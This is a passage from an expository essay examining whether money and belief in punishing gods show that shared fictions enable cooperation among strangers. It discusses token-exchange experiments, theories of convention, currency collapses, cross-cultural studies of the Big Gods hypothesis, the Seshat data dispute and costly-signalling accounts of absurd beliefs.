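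The Helsinki notes also describe a market in which everyone's past behaviour is public. Traders could then give their goods to anyone who wanted them and shun anyone who refused to do the same. With *x* at 1/10, each would consume ten goods per hundred meetings, far more than with tokens. In a small band, people keep such a record through gossip. Among strangers, money partly replaces it, because a person who has a token has usually given somebody something for it.

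### Worthless tokens in the laboratory

In *Money and trust among strangers*, Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2013) tested whether people would use tokens that they did not need. They put 448 students at Purdue University in Indiana into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 32. In every round, a computer paired the members of each group at random and made one of each pair a producer and the other a consumer. A producer who helped got 2 points and gave the consumer 20. If she refused, both got 8. Helping left her 6 points worse off and the consumer 12 points better off. The game had no fixed end, and after the opening rounds, each round had a 93 per cent chance of being followed by another.

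The players never learned whom they had met, but they all saw how much the whole group cooperated. This made full cooperation possible without tokens. Suppose everyone helps until somebody refuses, and then nobody helps again. A producer who refuses gains 6 once. In later rounds she loses 12 whenever she is a consumer and saves 6 whenever she is a producer, an average loss of 3 per round. As in the repeated game between traders, helping is the better choice if the next round has enough weight, which here means at least 2/3. The chance of another round was 93 per cent, well above that threshold.

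In half the sessions the experimenters also handed out tokens. Consumers could give a token away or offer it in return for help, and producers could demand one. Participants could not exchange tokens for cash and did not have to use them. *Cooperation among strangers with and without a monetary system* (Bigoni, Camera and Casari, 2020) reports how often producers helped. The figures for tokens include only meetings in which the consumer had one to offer.

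| Group size | Help without tokens | Help with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.7% | 54.0% |
| 4 | 49.1% | 54.6% |
| 8 | 34.2% | 47.9% |
| 32 | 28.5% | 51.7% |

Without tokens, cooperation fell steeply as groups grew, even though the payoffs and the quality of information stayed the same. A player in a pair could return a favour directly, but in a group of 32 the chance of meeting the same person again in the next round was 3.2 per cent. Larger groups were also more likely to include people who followed different rules. With tokens, group size made no significant difference to cooperation.

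Tokens also did harm, most clearly in pairs, where help dropped by almost 17 percentage points. Two people who could have taken turns began to charge each other for help. Across all group sizes, producers helped 45.6 per cent of the time when there were no tokens, but when tokens existed, they helped a consumer who had run out only 13.9 per cent of the time. Gabriele Camera told Live Science, in *Want Cooperation?*, that there was "a clear social cost from using the tokens".

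The table leaves out those meetings, which makes tokens look more helpful than they were. In groups of four, the consumer had no token in 39.5 per cent of meetings. If producers helped in 13.9 per cent of these, the overall rate of help was about 39 per cent, ten points lower than without tokens. If consumers in groups of 32 ran out as often, the overall rate was about 37 per cent, still well above the 28.5 per cent without tokens. On this rough estimate, tokens increased helping in large groups of strangers but reduced it in groups of four.

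Bigoni and colleagues attribute the benefit in large groups to how refusals to help are punished. Without tokens, players help because a refusal could lead everyone to stop helping, so a single refusal can ruin cooperation for all 32 players. With tokens, a producer who refuses does not earn one, and has nothing to offer when she next needs help. Two players can also trade help for a token whatever the rest of the group does. In a related experiment with groups of four, tokens shifted earnings from people who rarely helped to people who often did.

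The students had used money all their lives and may have brought the habit to the experiment. Bigoni and colleagues reply that token use was far from universal at first and grew with practice. That weakens the objection, but it doesn't show that people who had never heard of money would have done the same. The experiment is stronger evidence that using money doesn't require a false belief, because the experimenters deceived nobody and the players used the tokens even though they could see that the tokens were worth nothing outside the game.

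### Is "fiction" the right word?

Several philosophers have described this sort of arrangement without calling it a fiction. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis defined a convention, roughly, as a pattern of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it, although another pattern would have worked as well if everyone had adopted it. Lewis also required that all this be common knowledge. Following a convention doesn't require anyone to hold a false belief. Driving on the left fits the definition, and so does accepting shell beads as money in one region and silver in another.

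John Searle, in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), gave a formula for facts that exist only because people accept them: X counts as Y in context C. A piece of paper printed by the proper authority (X) counts as money (Y) in the United States (C). Searle held that these facts depend on people's attitudes, but that individuals can still be wrong about them. Someone who thinks a forged note is genuine is mistaken, even though people created the distinction between forged and genuine notes.

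Searle's formula does not explain why people follow some rules of this kind and ignore others. Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala's *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* (2015) proposes that institutions are rules in equilibrium, meaning that each person has reason to follow the rule as long as the others do. Hindriks and Guala also argue that "this paper counts as money" can be rewritten as an ordinary instruction, such as "if someone offers you this paper, accept it as payment". The word "money" is then shorthand for the instruction and the conditions under which it applies. In the Kiyotaki-Wright model, a ruler can declare that tokens count as money, but traders will refuse them if *a* stays below *x*.

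Stories have a smaller role in this account, but they still have one. The model has two stable equilibria and does not determine which one a society ends up in. A proclamation, a custom or a tale about a founding king could make everyone expect money to be accepted, and make that expectation common knowledge. The tale would work even on listeners who thought the king had never lived.

Tom Morris, a philosopher who wrote about Harari's TED talk in 2017, objects to the word "fiction" for similar reasons. He says it suggests "a concocted falsehood that many people are somehow made to believe", which he thinks Harari's argument does not need. In his view, money rests on conventions of usage. One reader of *Sapiens* has suggested the term "constructed fact", as opposed to "measured fact", which keeps Harari's point that people made the thing without implying that it is untrue.

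Harari replies that his fictions are neither lies nor frauds, because most people sincerely believe in them. This rules out the idea that somebody is tricking everyone else, but it does not settle whether the beliefs are true, since sincere people are often wrong. On money, though, Harari comes close to agreeing with his critics. He writes in *Sapiens* that religion requires people to believe in something, whereas money requires them to believe that other people believe in something. The belief about money concerns other people's behaviour, and anyone can check it by trying to buy something.

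People hold false beliefs about money, such as that gold in a vault backs every note, and such an error could be useful. Suppose traders wrongly think that a token pays its holder a small income. With *x* at 1/10 and half the traders holding tokens, they would accept a token even if they expected everyone else to refuse it, as long as the imagined income per round was worth more than 1/200 of the enjoyment of a good. The equilibrium in which nobody accepts tokens would then disappear. This is the best case that money offers for the strong claim. But a token that really paid an income would have the same effect, and the effect would last even after people checked whether the income was real. If the income were too large, real or imagined, people would hoard their tokens and trade would stop.

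### Taxes, and what happens when a currency collapses

A government can give people a real reason to want its notes by demanding them in taxes. Georg Friedrich Knapp, a German economist, argued in *The State Theory of Money* (1905) that money is a creation of the law, and that what counts as money depends on what the state accepts in payment. Later economists, including supporters of modern monetary theory, explained the demand for state money mainly by taxes. If people must hand over the state's own notes every year or lose their property, they will sell goods and labour to get them. Colonial governments in Africa did this when they imposed hut taxes payable in their own currency, partly to push people into paid work.

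The tax theory fits the search model. If some traders need tokens for their taxes, they will accept them whatever anyone else does. With *x* at 1/10, once these taxpayers make up more than a tenth of all traders, *a* exceeds *x* and everyone else does better by accepting tokens too. A tax on a minority can therefore determine what the whole market uses as money. Harari himself says people trust a currency partly because their king demands it in taxes and their priest demands it in tithes. Taxpayers' belief that the state will punish them if they don't pay is usually true.

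Taxes cannot be the whole explanation, because the students at Purdue owed none and the shell-bead users had no state. Bigoni and colleagues also produced a small currency collapse without any government. Players in groups of eight alternated between producer and consumer, and each round had a 75 per cent chance of being followed by another. With one token for every two players, 71.9 per cent of producers helped in the last game, compared with 47.1 per cent without tokens. The experimenters then gave 48 new players five tokens each, ten times the previous supply. These players could expect about three more rounds and already had enough tokens to buy help for ten, so they had little reason to earn more. In their last game only 14.6 per cent of producers helped, far fewer than in the groups without tokens.

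In *Money, Inflation, and Trading Behavior*, Babutsidze, Bonetto and colleagues likewise found, in theory and in experiments, that inflation can reduce trust in money and push traders into a less productive equilibrium.

Zimbabwe's currency is a harder test of the tax theory, because it collapsed while the state that issued it was still collecting taxes. The government had been printing money to pay for its spending. In 2007 it ordered shops to cut their prices, and police arrested shopkeepers who disobeyed. Steve Hanke and Alex Kwok estimated in *On the Measurement of Zimbabwe's Hyperinflation* (2009) that by November 2008 prices were doubling about once a day. Sellers increasingly insisted on American dollars or South African rand, often illegally. Early in 2009 the government allowed people to trade in foreign currencies and began collecting taxes in them.

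Taxes and police were evidently not enough to keep the currency in use. Supporters of the tax theory can reply that a tax creates demand only for the notes people need to pay it, and the government was printing vastly more than that. This is fair, but it means that a currency's value depends on how much people expect the state to print as well as on what they owe. The expectations theory explains the currency's collapse more directly. A shopkeeper who took a note in the morning had to ask what it would buy by evening, and each seller who refused it gave the next one more reason to refuse. Zimbabweans could give up their currency without seeing through a myth, because they correctly predicted that it would soon be worthless. People who kept trusting it lost their savings.

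Somalia's central government and central bank collapsed in 1991, but people went on using the old shilling notes for many years with no national tax office to demand them. Traders even accepted forged notes. Under the original rule a forgery did not count as money, so Searle would have to say that Somalis had adopted a new rule. Hindriks and Guala's account explains why they could, since a forged note that the next person will take is as useful as a genuine one. Taxes may well have helped to establish the shilling, but it stayed in use without them.

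### Which claim money supports

Money is excellent evidence for the weak claim. Strangers trade for tokens when they expect other strangers to accept them, and stop when they lose that expectation. Money supports the middle claim only if "others will take this" counts as a shared story, which stretches the word "story" as far as applying it to the Turkana rule against cowardice did. Stories in the ordinary sense may help a society settle on a currency, as taxes and habit can, though neither the model nor the experiment relies on them.

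There is very little support for the strong claim that money depends on a false belief. A false belief in hidden gold might make a currency more secure, but the belief money requires is true as long as enough people hold it. Money, Harari's most widely shared fiction, therefore works without its users being irrational.

Other forms of large-scale cooperation may still need false beliefs, because money solves an unusually easy problem, in which both sides can deliver at once. In the experiment, the software completed each swap of help for a token, so nobody could take one and withhold the other. Shops do much the same by handing over goods at the till. But a Turkana warrior who holds his place in a raid gets nothing at that moment from the strangers beside him, and a person who keeps a promise when nobody is watching has no one there to give anything in return.

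## Gods who punish, and cooperation with distant believers

People who believe in an all-seeing god expect every broken promise to be discovered. The psychologist Ara Norenzayan, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues think this expectation helped make cooperation between strangers possible. Their Big Gods hypothesis, named after Norenzayan's 2013 book, holds that belief in gods who watch and punish makes people treat distant fellow believers more fairly, and that this lets societies grow.

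The hypothesis starts from ordinary habits of thought, such as seeing purposes in nature and imagining minds without bodies, which incline people everywhere to believe in spirits. Some groups came to believe that their gods also cared how people treated one another. Members could then deal more safely with fellow believers they had never met, so the group could grow and outcompete its neighbours. In Norenzayan's early version, belief in these gods drove the first rise of complex societies. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) point out in *Big Gods and big science* that by 2016 the hypothesis was that such belief was one of several things that helped complex societies consolidate and expand.

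The Big Gods hypothesis is narrower than Harari's claim that any widely shared story, whether about a god or a nation, can bring strangers together. It requires a story that changes what each believer expects to gain by cheating. It therefore predicts that two peoples with equally popular stories will behave differently if only one of the stories has a god who punishes. It also requires literal belief, because someone who thinks hell is a useful invention has no reason to fear it, whereas money works without literal belief. If no such gods exist, the hypothesis is the best candidate so far for supporting the strong claim that false beliefs made large-scale cooperation possible.

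### A game in which cheating shows only in the averages

Researchers have used the random allocation game to find out how fair people are when nobody is watching. A player sits alone with 30 coins, two cups and a die with two colours. One cup might belong to the player and the other to an anonymous fellow believer in a distant village. For each coin, the player thinks of one of the cups and then rolls the die. If it shows one colour, the coin should go into that cup, and if it shows the other, into the opposite cup. The researchers then pay each cup's owner the money in it. Because they cannot know which cup the player was thinking of, he can keep every coin without anyone being able to prove that he cheated.

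An honest player puts an average of 15 coins into each cup, whichever cup he thinks of, because the die reverses his choice half the time. About one honest player in twenty will end up with 20 or more coins in his own cup by luck. The standard deviation is √(30 × ½ × ½), or about 2.7 coins, for one honest player, and a tenth of that for the average of 100 players. If 100 players kept an average of 16 coins each, luck would be a poor explanation, because honest players would average that many less than once in 5,000 tries. The game can therefore measure how much a group cheats without showing which players cheated.

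Purzycki and colleagues (2016), in *Moralistic gods, supernatural punishment and the expansion of human sociality*, reported results from 591 people in eight societies. Players who thought their god watched and punished people showed less favouritism towards themselves and their neighbours when the other recipient was a distant believer.

Lang, Purzycki and colleagues (2019), in *Moralizing gods, impartiality and religious parochialism across 15 societies*, enlarged the sample to 2,228 people, including the original 591. The sample included Turkana herders, Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Hindus in Mauritius and Buddhists in the Siberian republic of Tyva. Some played the random allocation game and others the dictator game, in which players divide ten coins between two cups as they choose. In each society the researchers picked a god whom local people described as concerned with how they treat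 one another. Players answered four yes-or-no questions about whether this god could and would watch and punish people, and their answers gave them a score from 0 to 1. The table shows how giving changed between the lowest and highest scores, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Possible recipients | Odds of a coin going to the second recipient (random allocation game) | Coins for the second recipient, out of ten (dictator game) |
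|---|---|---|
| Self or distant believer | +26% (+6 to +49) | +1.25 (+0.25 to +2.24) |
| Neighbour or distant believer | +22% (+3 to +45) | +0.89 (+0.07 to +1.70) |
| Self or member of another religion | +8% (−21 to +49) | +1.23 (+0.08 to +2.39) |
| Distant believer or member of another religion | −10% (−34 to +24) | −0.33 (−1.20 to +0.54) |

Suppose a player who gave his god the lowest score would give 13 of the 30 coins to a distant believer. Raising the odds by 26 per cent would bring this to 14.7, a gain of only 1.7 coins. But if he thought of his own cup every time, his cheating would fall sharply, from about one unfavourable roll in eight to about one in fifty. This is the biggest difference the scale allows. Typical believers differed by much less, because most players gave their god the highest score and very few the lowest.

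Distant believers clearly benefited, but the estimates for members of other religions are too uncertain to establish either kindness or hostility, partly because only about 260 people played those versions of the random allocation game. Players with stricter gods did give outsiders more in the dictator game, but this result was reliable only after the researchers allowed for how close and how similar the players felt to the other group. Belief in a stricter god tended to go with more generosity to outsiders at Christian sites and less elsewhere, though Lang and colleagues warn against making much of this. They also chose outside groups with whom the players were not in direct conflict, so their results may not apply to religions at war.

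In these games, belief that a god rewards people made no reliable difference, whereas belief that a god punishes them may have. This fits poorly with Harari's example of bananas in chimpanzee heaven, which assumes that humans, unlike chimpanzees, respond to promises of divine reward.

A god's moral concerns may matter less for cooperation than its power to know and punish. In *Gods are watching and so what?*, Bendixen, Lightner and colleagues (2023) returned to the data from the 15 societies and examined people's lists of what angered their god. At a few sites, players who listed only moral offences were about five percentage points more likely to give a distant believer a coin than players who listed none, though the data there were also compatible with little or no effect. There was no reliable pattern across the sites. Higher ratings of how much the god knew and how readily it punished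 still tended to go with fairer play. Bendixen and colleagues suggest that a god's anger at murder may not affect how people play a game with coins.

### Whether religious reminders make people more generous

The ratings cannot show that belief makes people fair, because fair people may find it easier to imagine a strict god. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to a religion, but they can remind a random half of participants of the religion they already have, which psychologists call priming. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Azim Shariff and Norenzayan (2007) asked people in Canada to unscramble sentences, some of which contained words such as "God" and "divine". People who had seen these words gave more to a stranger in a dictator game.

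The result has not replicated well. Gomes and McCullough (2015) registered their plan in advance, repeated the experiment with many more people, and found no effect. Shariff and colleagues (2016) combined 93 experiments on religious priming and concluded that it makes believers more generous. But experiments that find an effect are more likely to be published, and researchers don't agree on how to correct for this. Van Elk and colleagues (2015) tried two corrections on the same body of research and found a positive effect with only one of them.

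Lang and colleagues tested priming outside the laboratory. At some sites, people played either in a temple or in an ordinary place. At others, they played on a cloth printed with religious images, or with religious objects nearby. In both games, people reminded of the punishing god gave distant believers about as much as people given no reminder. People reminded of a less strict local god gave slightly less than those reminded of the punishing one. The researchers attribute the missing effect to most of these believers already splitting the coins about evenly, which left little for a reminder to change. This is reasonable, but it means the experiment could not confirm the hypothesis for the people it most applies to.

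In the random allocation game, people reminded of the punishing god gave slightly more to members of other religions than people given no reminder, an effect the researchers had not predicted. If the finding holds up, thinking about a god may make people fairer in general, whereas believing in a stricter god seems to help mainly fellow believers.

Results from other field studies are also mixed. Bendixen and colleagues cite an experiment among the Ik of Uganda in which people reminded of supernatural punishment gave more to a needy member of their community. They also cite a study by Ge and colleagues that found no clear link between belief in such punishment and charitable giving. The Ik reminder may have worked because it was explicit and suited to the local religion, unlike a few words hidden in a sentence.

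### Which came first, big societies or punishing gods

If punishing gods made large societies possible, they should appear in the historical record before those societies or as they grow. At first, the record seemed to show that they came later. Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2019), in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, used Seshat, a database of historical and archaeological evidence about past societies, coded century by century. They covered 414 societies in 30 regions over 10,000 years. For each society, they combined 51 measures, such as population and levels of government, into one score for social complexity. They also recorded whether people believed in moralizing gods, which here include impersonal forces such as karma.

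Twelve regions had enough data to compare the centuries before and after belief in moralizing gods appeared. Social complexity grew more than five times as fast before as after. In ten of the twelve regions, these gods appeared within a century of the society passing a complexity score that corresponds to roughly a million people. Whitehouse and colleagues concluded that moralizing gods were not needed to build complex societies, though they might help hold together empires of many peoples.

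The trouble lay in how the team had handled gaps in the record. An invented region shows how this can produce the result:

| Century | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 5,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Written sources on religion | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Evidence of a punishing god | unknown | unknown | unknown | present | present |
| Unknowns coded as absent | absent | absent | absent | present | present |
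| What people may really have believed | absent | present | present | present | present |

If the unknowns are coded as absent, the population grows 200-fold before the god appears and hardly at all afterwards. If the last row is right, it grows fourfold before and 60-fold after. The evidence doesn't distinguish between the two histories, because small societies rarely leave writing and unwritten beliefs rarely leave traces.

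Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, found that 490 of the 801 records behind the original statistical tests, or 61 per cent, listed moralizing gods as unknown. The original analysis had counted all of these as absences, and the original paper did not mention it. The database contained a known absence before the first known presence in only one of the twelve regions, the middle Yellow River valley in China. Hawaiians probably believed in gods who punished wrongdoing long before contact with Europeans, but the database dated this belief to the arrival of Europeans who could write about it.

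Beheim and colleagues then moved the first appearance of moralizing gods back by one century in every region, the smallest step possible in the database. This reversed the result, with complexity growing faster after the gods appeared than before. In six of the regions, such gods first appear in the record together with conquerors or missionaries. For three of these, the database lists the conquering empire's population as the region's own, so the recorded population rises from a few thousand to 18 to 22 million within a century. Moving the date by a hundred years determines whether this jump counts as growth before or after the gods appeared. When Beheim and colleagues left out all six regions, growth before and after no longer differed reliably.

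This shows that the original conclusion was fragile, but it does not establish that the gods came first. When Beheim and colleagues left out the unknown records, their analysis predicted moralizing gods in societies of far fewer than a million people. But nearly all the remaining records show a moralizing god, so a model fitted to them will give such gods a high probability in almost any society. With hardly any confirmed absences, the database cannot show when the belief arrived, however researchers treat the unknown records.

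Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the paper in 2021. They said they should have labelled many of the earlier records "absent" or "inferred absent", and began doing so with help from historians and other specialists. For the Paris Basin before the Roman conquest, for example, they inferred that morality between people was not religion's main concern, because it was not the main concern of any known pre-Christian polytheism in Europe. But they also inferred that people there expected the gods to punish oath-breakers, because oaths in many Indo-European languages have similar wording. For the Mande people of the inland Niger Delta, they found too little evidence for any inference and left the entry as unknown.

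*Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues, 2022) reported the same main conclusion from the corrected data, that the largest increases in complexity came before Big Gods. A companion study, *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2021), scored moralizing religion on seven features instead of recording it only as present or absent. The features included whether punishment was certain and whether it fell on the guilty individual or the whole group. The study then tested which conditions in one century predicted the score in the next. Warfare and productive farming helped to explain the rise of both moralizing religion and complex societies, which on this account is why the two appear together. The study found no sign that religion had driven complexity.

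Purzycki, Bendixen and Lightner (2023) rejected this too in *Coding, causality, and statistical craft*. They criticised every stage of the new work, from producing the data to reporting the results, and concluded that the origins of supernatural punishment "remain unresolved". They objected, among other things, that the team had merely relabelled missing values as inferred absences. Turchin and colleagues replied that they had given their reasons in 210 pages of historical narratives, which they accused the critics of not having consulted.

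These reasons make the new coding better than the old. But it infers what people in the Paris Basin believed around 3000 BCE from the beliefs of their distant successors. That assumes religion changed slowly, and there are no written sources to check this against. The new results are some evidence against the early version of the Big Gods hypothesis, but they depend on expert judgement where direct evidence is missing.

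The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests about whether small societies believed in supernatural punishment, a point that matters more for Harari. The Seshat experts felt able to judge 27 local religions. They found at least some supernatural punishment for moral offences in 18 of them, several of which belonged to small societies with little or no writing. Bendixen and colleagues, several of whom are among Seshat's critics, also say that such beliefs are common in small societies. According to the study that Scientific American describes in *Complex Societies Evolved without Belief in All-Powerful Deity*, general beliefs in supernatural punishment tended to come before political complexity in Austronesia, the islands between Madagascar and Easter Island, whereas supreme moralizing gods came after it. If many small societies already feared supernatural punishment, that fear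 cannot by itself explain why only some of them grew into empires.

### Belief, ritual and other people

Believers in a strict god often worship together, know one another and have neighbours who punish wrongdoing. Any of these could make them more cooperative, even if their belief itself had no effect.

The random allocation game rules out some of these explanations better than the historical record does. Neighbours cannot punish cheating they cannot detect. Friendships formed at worship should lead players to favour the local people they worship with, but players with stricter gods favoured them less. This makes the belief itself a more likely cause. Communities with strict gods may still also teach people to be fair to strangers, and people may keep the habit when they are alone. Lang and colleagues controlled for age, poverty, attitudes to the police and several other factors in their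 main models, but not for how often a player attended worship. Peter Richerson, whose review of large forager hunts came up earlier, told The Christian Century that strict gods may be "associated with stronger institutions rather than being scared of going to hell".

Whitehouse's most developed rival explanation is ritual. Frequent, standardised worship could give people across a large territory a common identity even if their god did not care how they treated one another. In the retracted paper, Whitehouse and colleagues dated this kind of ritual an average of 1,100 years before moralizing gods, and concluded that how people worshipped may have mattered more than whom they worshipped. That gap is not strong evidence, because the missing records that made the gods appear too late would also have made the gap look too long. They also acknowledged that their comparison of growth rates before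 and after such rituals was inconclusive. Rituals can also build trust by being demanding, which would not depend on fear of a god either.

The strong claim requires fear of a god to promote cooperation better than a true belief does, such as the belief that a court will punish fraud. Shariff and Norenzayan tested something close to this in a second experiment in 2007. Words such as "police", "jury" and "contract" increased giving about as much as religious words did. Turchin and colleagues cite similar findings and suggest that religious reminders may work by bringing moral rules to mind, whatever people think is behind those rules. In Lang and colleagues' dictator games, people reminded of the punishing god gave distant believers somewhat more than people reminded of secular authorities such as the police, but the difference was uncertain. Some of these players lived far from the police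 and may have expected no authority except a god to notice what they did.

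## Absurd beliefs and costly rituals as proof of loyalty

Belief in a punishing god would help strangers cooperate just as well if the god existed. Harari has also made the bolder argument that some stories help because they are false. In *Why Fiction Trumps Truth*, a New York Times essay, Harari (2019) gave three advantages that fiction has over truth in uniting people. If he is right, the strong claim holds because false stories help people cooperate in a way that courts and true beliefs cannot.

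### Three advantages of fiction

The first advantage of fictions is that they tend to be local, whereas anyone can discover a truth. A stranger in the jungle who says that the sun rises in the east may simply have watched it, but one who says that the sun is the eye of a giant frog leaping across the sky has almost certainly learned this from the tribe. The second is that an outlandish story is harder to believe, so believing it is better proof of loyalty. Harari compares this to the peacock's tail, which is so heavy and conspicuous that only a fit bird can survive with one. Followers who believe a leader only when he tells the truth have not proved their loyalty, and Harari suggests that shrewd leaders may sometimes talk nonsense to find out who is devoted to them. The third advantage, which he thinks matters most, is that the truth is often painful.

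Leaders can avoid painful truths without saying anything false, by praising what the nation did well and not mentioning its massacres. A tribe also does not need a false story to recognise its members, since a password or an accent would work as well, and a spy could quickly learn the frog story. The strong claim therefore depends mainly on the idea that believing something absurd proves loyalty.

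Harari argues that even fanatics can confine their irrationality to some subjects, so people who get used to believing nonsense won't necessarily make bad decisions about everything else. The Nazis believed a bogus racial theory but planned the train timetables to Auschwitz rationally. The Scientific Revolution began in a Europe that burned heretics, and Isaac Newton apparently spent more time looking for secret messages in the Bible than on the laws of physics.

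The Nazis are a poor example because their racial theory also damaged their science. In 1933 the German government dismissed Jewish scholars from the universities. The physicist Hans Bethe lost his post because his mother came from a Jewish family. He later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the atomic bomb.

In *Coalitional Instincts*, the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2017) better explains when people can keep nonsense apart from the rest of their thinking. A party united by supernatural beliefs can change its mind about economics or climate without anyone seeming disloyal. But if members prove their loyalty by what they say about those subjects, anyone who revises their views looks like a traitor. Keeping beliefs separate was easier for Newton, whose theology had little to do with his physics, than for the Nazis, whose racial theory concerned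 the people who did the physics.

Harari's reply is also hard to reconcile with his own argument that absurd beliefs prove loyalty. If believers can keep an absurd belief from affecting their other decisions, they sacrifice very little by holding it, yet the belief can prove loyalty only if it requires a sacrifice. Both points can be true only if believers lose something else, such as other people's respect.

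### What makes a signal hard to fake

A costly signal is an act that shows commitment because an uncommitted person would not find it worth doing. For this to work, the benefit of membership must be greater than the act's burden on a loyal person but smaller than its burden on a faker.

Suppose a commune offers food and company worth 10 a month, and admits only people who give up alcohol, tobacco and trips to town. Loyal people lose 6 by giving these up, since they would rather be in the commune anyway, but a freeloader loses 13. Joining would leave a loyal person 4 better off and a freeloader 3 worse off, so only loyal people join. If the commune bans only tobacco, loyal people lose 3 and a freeloader loses 7, so both will want to join. If it demands so much that even loyal people lose 11, nobody will.

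A signal of loyalty need not do loyal people much harm. *Explaining costly religious practices* (Brusse, Handfield and Zollman, 2022) gives the example of a gang tattoo. It does no harm to a member who stays, but rivals may kill him if he tries to change sides, so only someone who means to stay will get one.

Words are much easier to fake. A faker can say that the sun is a frog's eye as easily as a believer can, and both may feel foolish saying it. Professing the story therefore distinguishes believers from fakers only if someone penalizes the fakers for it.

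### The price of an absurd claim

In *Signalling, Commitment, and Strategic Absurdities* (2022), the philosopher Daniel Williams argues that a group may adopt a belief that outsiders find absurd because its members show their commitment by putting up with the ridicule. He assumes that the members really hold the belief. Sincerity could matter because people are often good at spotting pretence. But if members can tell a sincere believer from a pretender, they may also be able to tell a loyal friend from a disloyal one, and then they hardly need the absurd belief as proof of loyalty.

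In *The origin and function of arbitrary signals*, Wernerfelt (2024) argues that a claim can show allegiance to a group whether or not the speaker believes it. His main example is the claim that Donald Trump's opponents stole the 2020 American presidential election, which can show allegiance to Trump's movement. People who make such a claim win acceptance from one side and contempt from the other. They may also enjoy supporting the cause, or dislike having to pretend.

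Wernerfelt illustrates this with a population split equally between supporters and opponents. Making the claim gives a supporter 1 unit of satisfaction and an opponent 1 unit of discomfort. Supporters value acceptance twice as much as opponents do, and contempt hurts everyone equally. The numbers below fit his example.

| Value of acceptance to an opponent | Cost of contempt | Supporter's net gain | Opponent's net gain | Who makes the claim |
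|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 5 | −1 | Supporters only |
| 6 | 4 | 9 | 1 | Everyone |
| 4 | 10 | −1 | −7 | Nobody |

The claim identifies supporters only in the top row. In the second row, acceptance is so attractive that opponents make the claim too, so it no longer distinguishes them from supporters. In the third, contempt deters even supporters from making it. In this model, a faker faces the same contempt as a loyal person but gets less in return.

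Proving loyalty doesn't require a false belief, or even a false statement. Wernerfelt's other examples are men who grew their hair long in the 1960s and women who smoked Virginia Slims, a cigarette that its makers advertised with feminist slogans. Growing long hair makes no claim, true or false. Harari is right that stating a truth everyone accepts proves no loyalty, but many truths are disputed, and stating one can prove loyalty if enough people punish those who say it. Someone in a dictatorship who says publicly that the government rigged an election proves her loyalty to the opposition, whether or not the accusation is true.

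It is also unclear whether people in practice treat absurd claims as better proof of loyalty. Wernerfelt cites a 2024 working paper by Ghezae and colleagues, which found that partisans did not expect to gain a better reputation by sharing falsehoods instead of truths, and that they did not gain one.

*Do conspiracy theories efficiently signal coalition membership?* (Mus, Bor and Petersen, 2022) tested the idea with a memory task. Americans saw photographs of eight young men, four black and four white, each with a statement about the environment. Half the men wanted more environmental protection and half wanted less. Some participants read statements that gave ordinary reasons for these views, and others read conspiracy theories. Participants then had to match the statements to the faces. People tend to confuse speakers they have mentally grouped together, so the mistakes show how participants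 sorted the men. If conspiracy theories mark sides more clearly, participants who read them should have confused men on the same side more often.

Conspiracy theories did not clearly increase how much participants sorted the men by side. In one experiment with 1,147 people, participants did this slightly less when both sides used conspiracy theories. In another, with 1,195 people, they did it slightly more when only one side used them. Both differences could easily have been due to chance. The test was fairly weak, because readers in an earlier trial had rated the conspiratorial statements as only about one point more conspiratorial than the ordinary ones. A wilder theory, or a more divisive subject than the environment, might have given a different result.

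### Painful rituals and strict communes

Rituals are harder to fake than words because participants can suffer in public. In Thaipusam Kavadi, a Tamil Hindu ritual, devotees in Mauritius walk for hours carrying decorated altars that often weigh more than 50 kilograms. Many have hooks or spikes through their skin. A freeloader could still endure the ritual to earn trust, then exploit it.

In *Why aren't we all hutterites?* (2003), the anthropologist Richard Sosis suggested that rituals seem less burdensome to devoted members, who were often raised with them. In *Estimated costs and benefits of participation in an extreme ritual in Mauritius* (2025), Kundtová Klocová, Kundt and colleagues tested this against another explanation, that believers expect more in return. They asked 369 Tamils and Christians to imagine either taking part in the ritual or hiking with a heavy backpack. Tamils expected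 the ritual to be less painful than Christians did, but more expensive. They also thought it more likely to cure illness and solve financial problems. Tamils most often answered that it would "certainly" help with money, while Christians most often chose the middle option.

False belief can therefore separate loyal members from freeloaders, even when the ritual is equally hard on both. Suppose membership is worth 10 to everybody and the ritual imposes a burden of 12 on everybody. Without belief, nobody would take part. If loyal members also expect a blessing worth 5, they expect a net gain of 3, while an unbelieving freeloader still expects a net loss of 2.

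The study only partly supports this explanation. The Christians were not freeloaders trying to join a Tamil community, and nobody had to carry out the ritual. Kundtová Klocová and colleagues also expected Tamils to think that a more intense performance would bring greater rewards, but the most common answer in both groups was that it would make no difference. A loyal member might still value the ritual for family tradition or the company of friends, which are real benefits.

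Making sacrifices for a belief may also help it spread. Brusse and colleagues describe churchgoers who watch one another put money in the collection plate and conclude that the givers must really believe. This makes the belief easier to adopt, and new believers then have a reason to give. Researchers call such sacrifices credibility-enhancing displays. These displays can strengthen any belief that people make sacrifices for, including a true one.

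*Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) used records on 83 nineteenth-century American communes to examine whether groups that demand more of their members last longer. Commune members share work and its proceeds, so each would gain by leaving the work to others, and a commune where too many did so would soon fail. Sosis and Bressler counted the rules that required sacrifices from members, such as bans on meat, alcohol or tobacco and limits on sex, dress, possessions and contact with outsiders.

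Religious communes imposed more than twice as many of these rules as secular ones. Religious communes with more rules tended to last longer, but the number of rules made no clear difference among secular communes. An earlier study by Sosis of 200 American communes found that religious ones were about four times as likely as secular ones to survive any given year.

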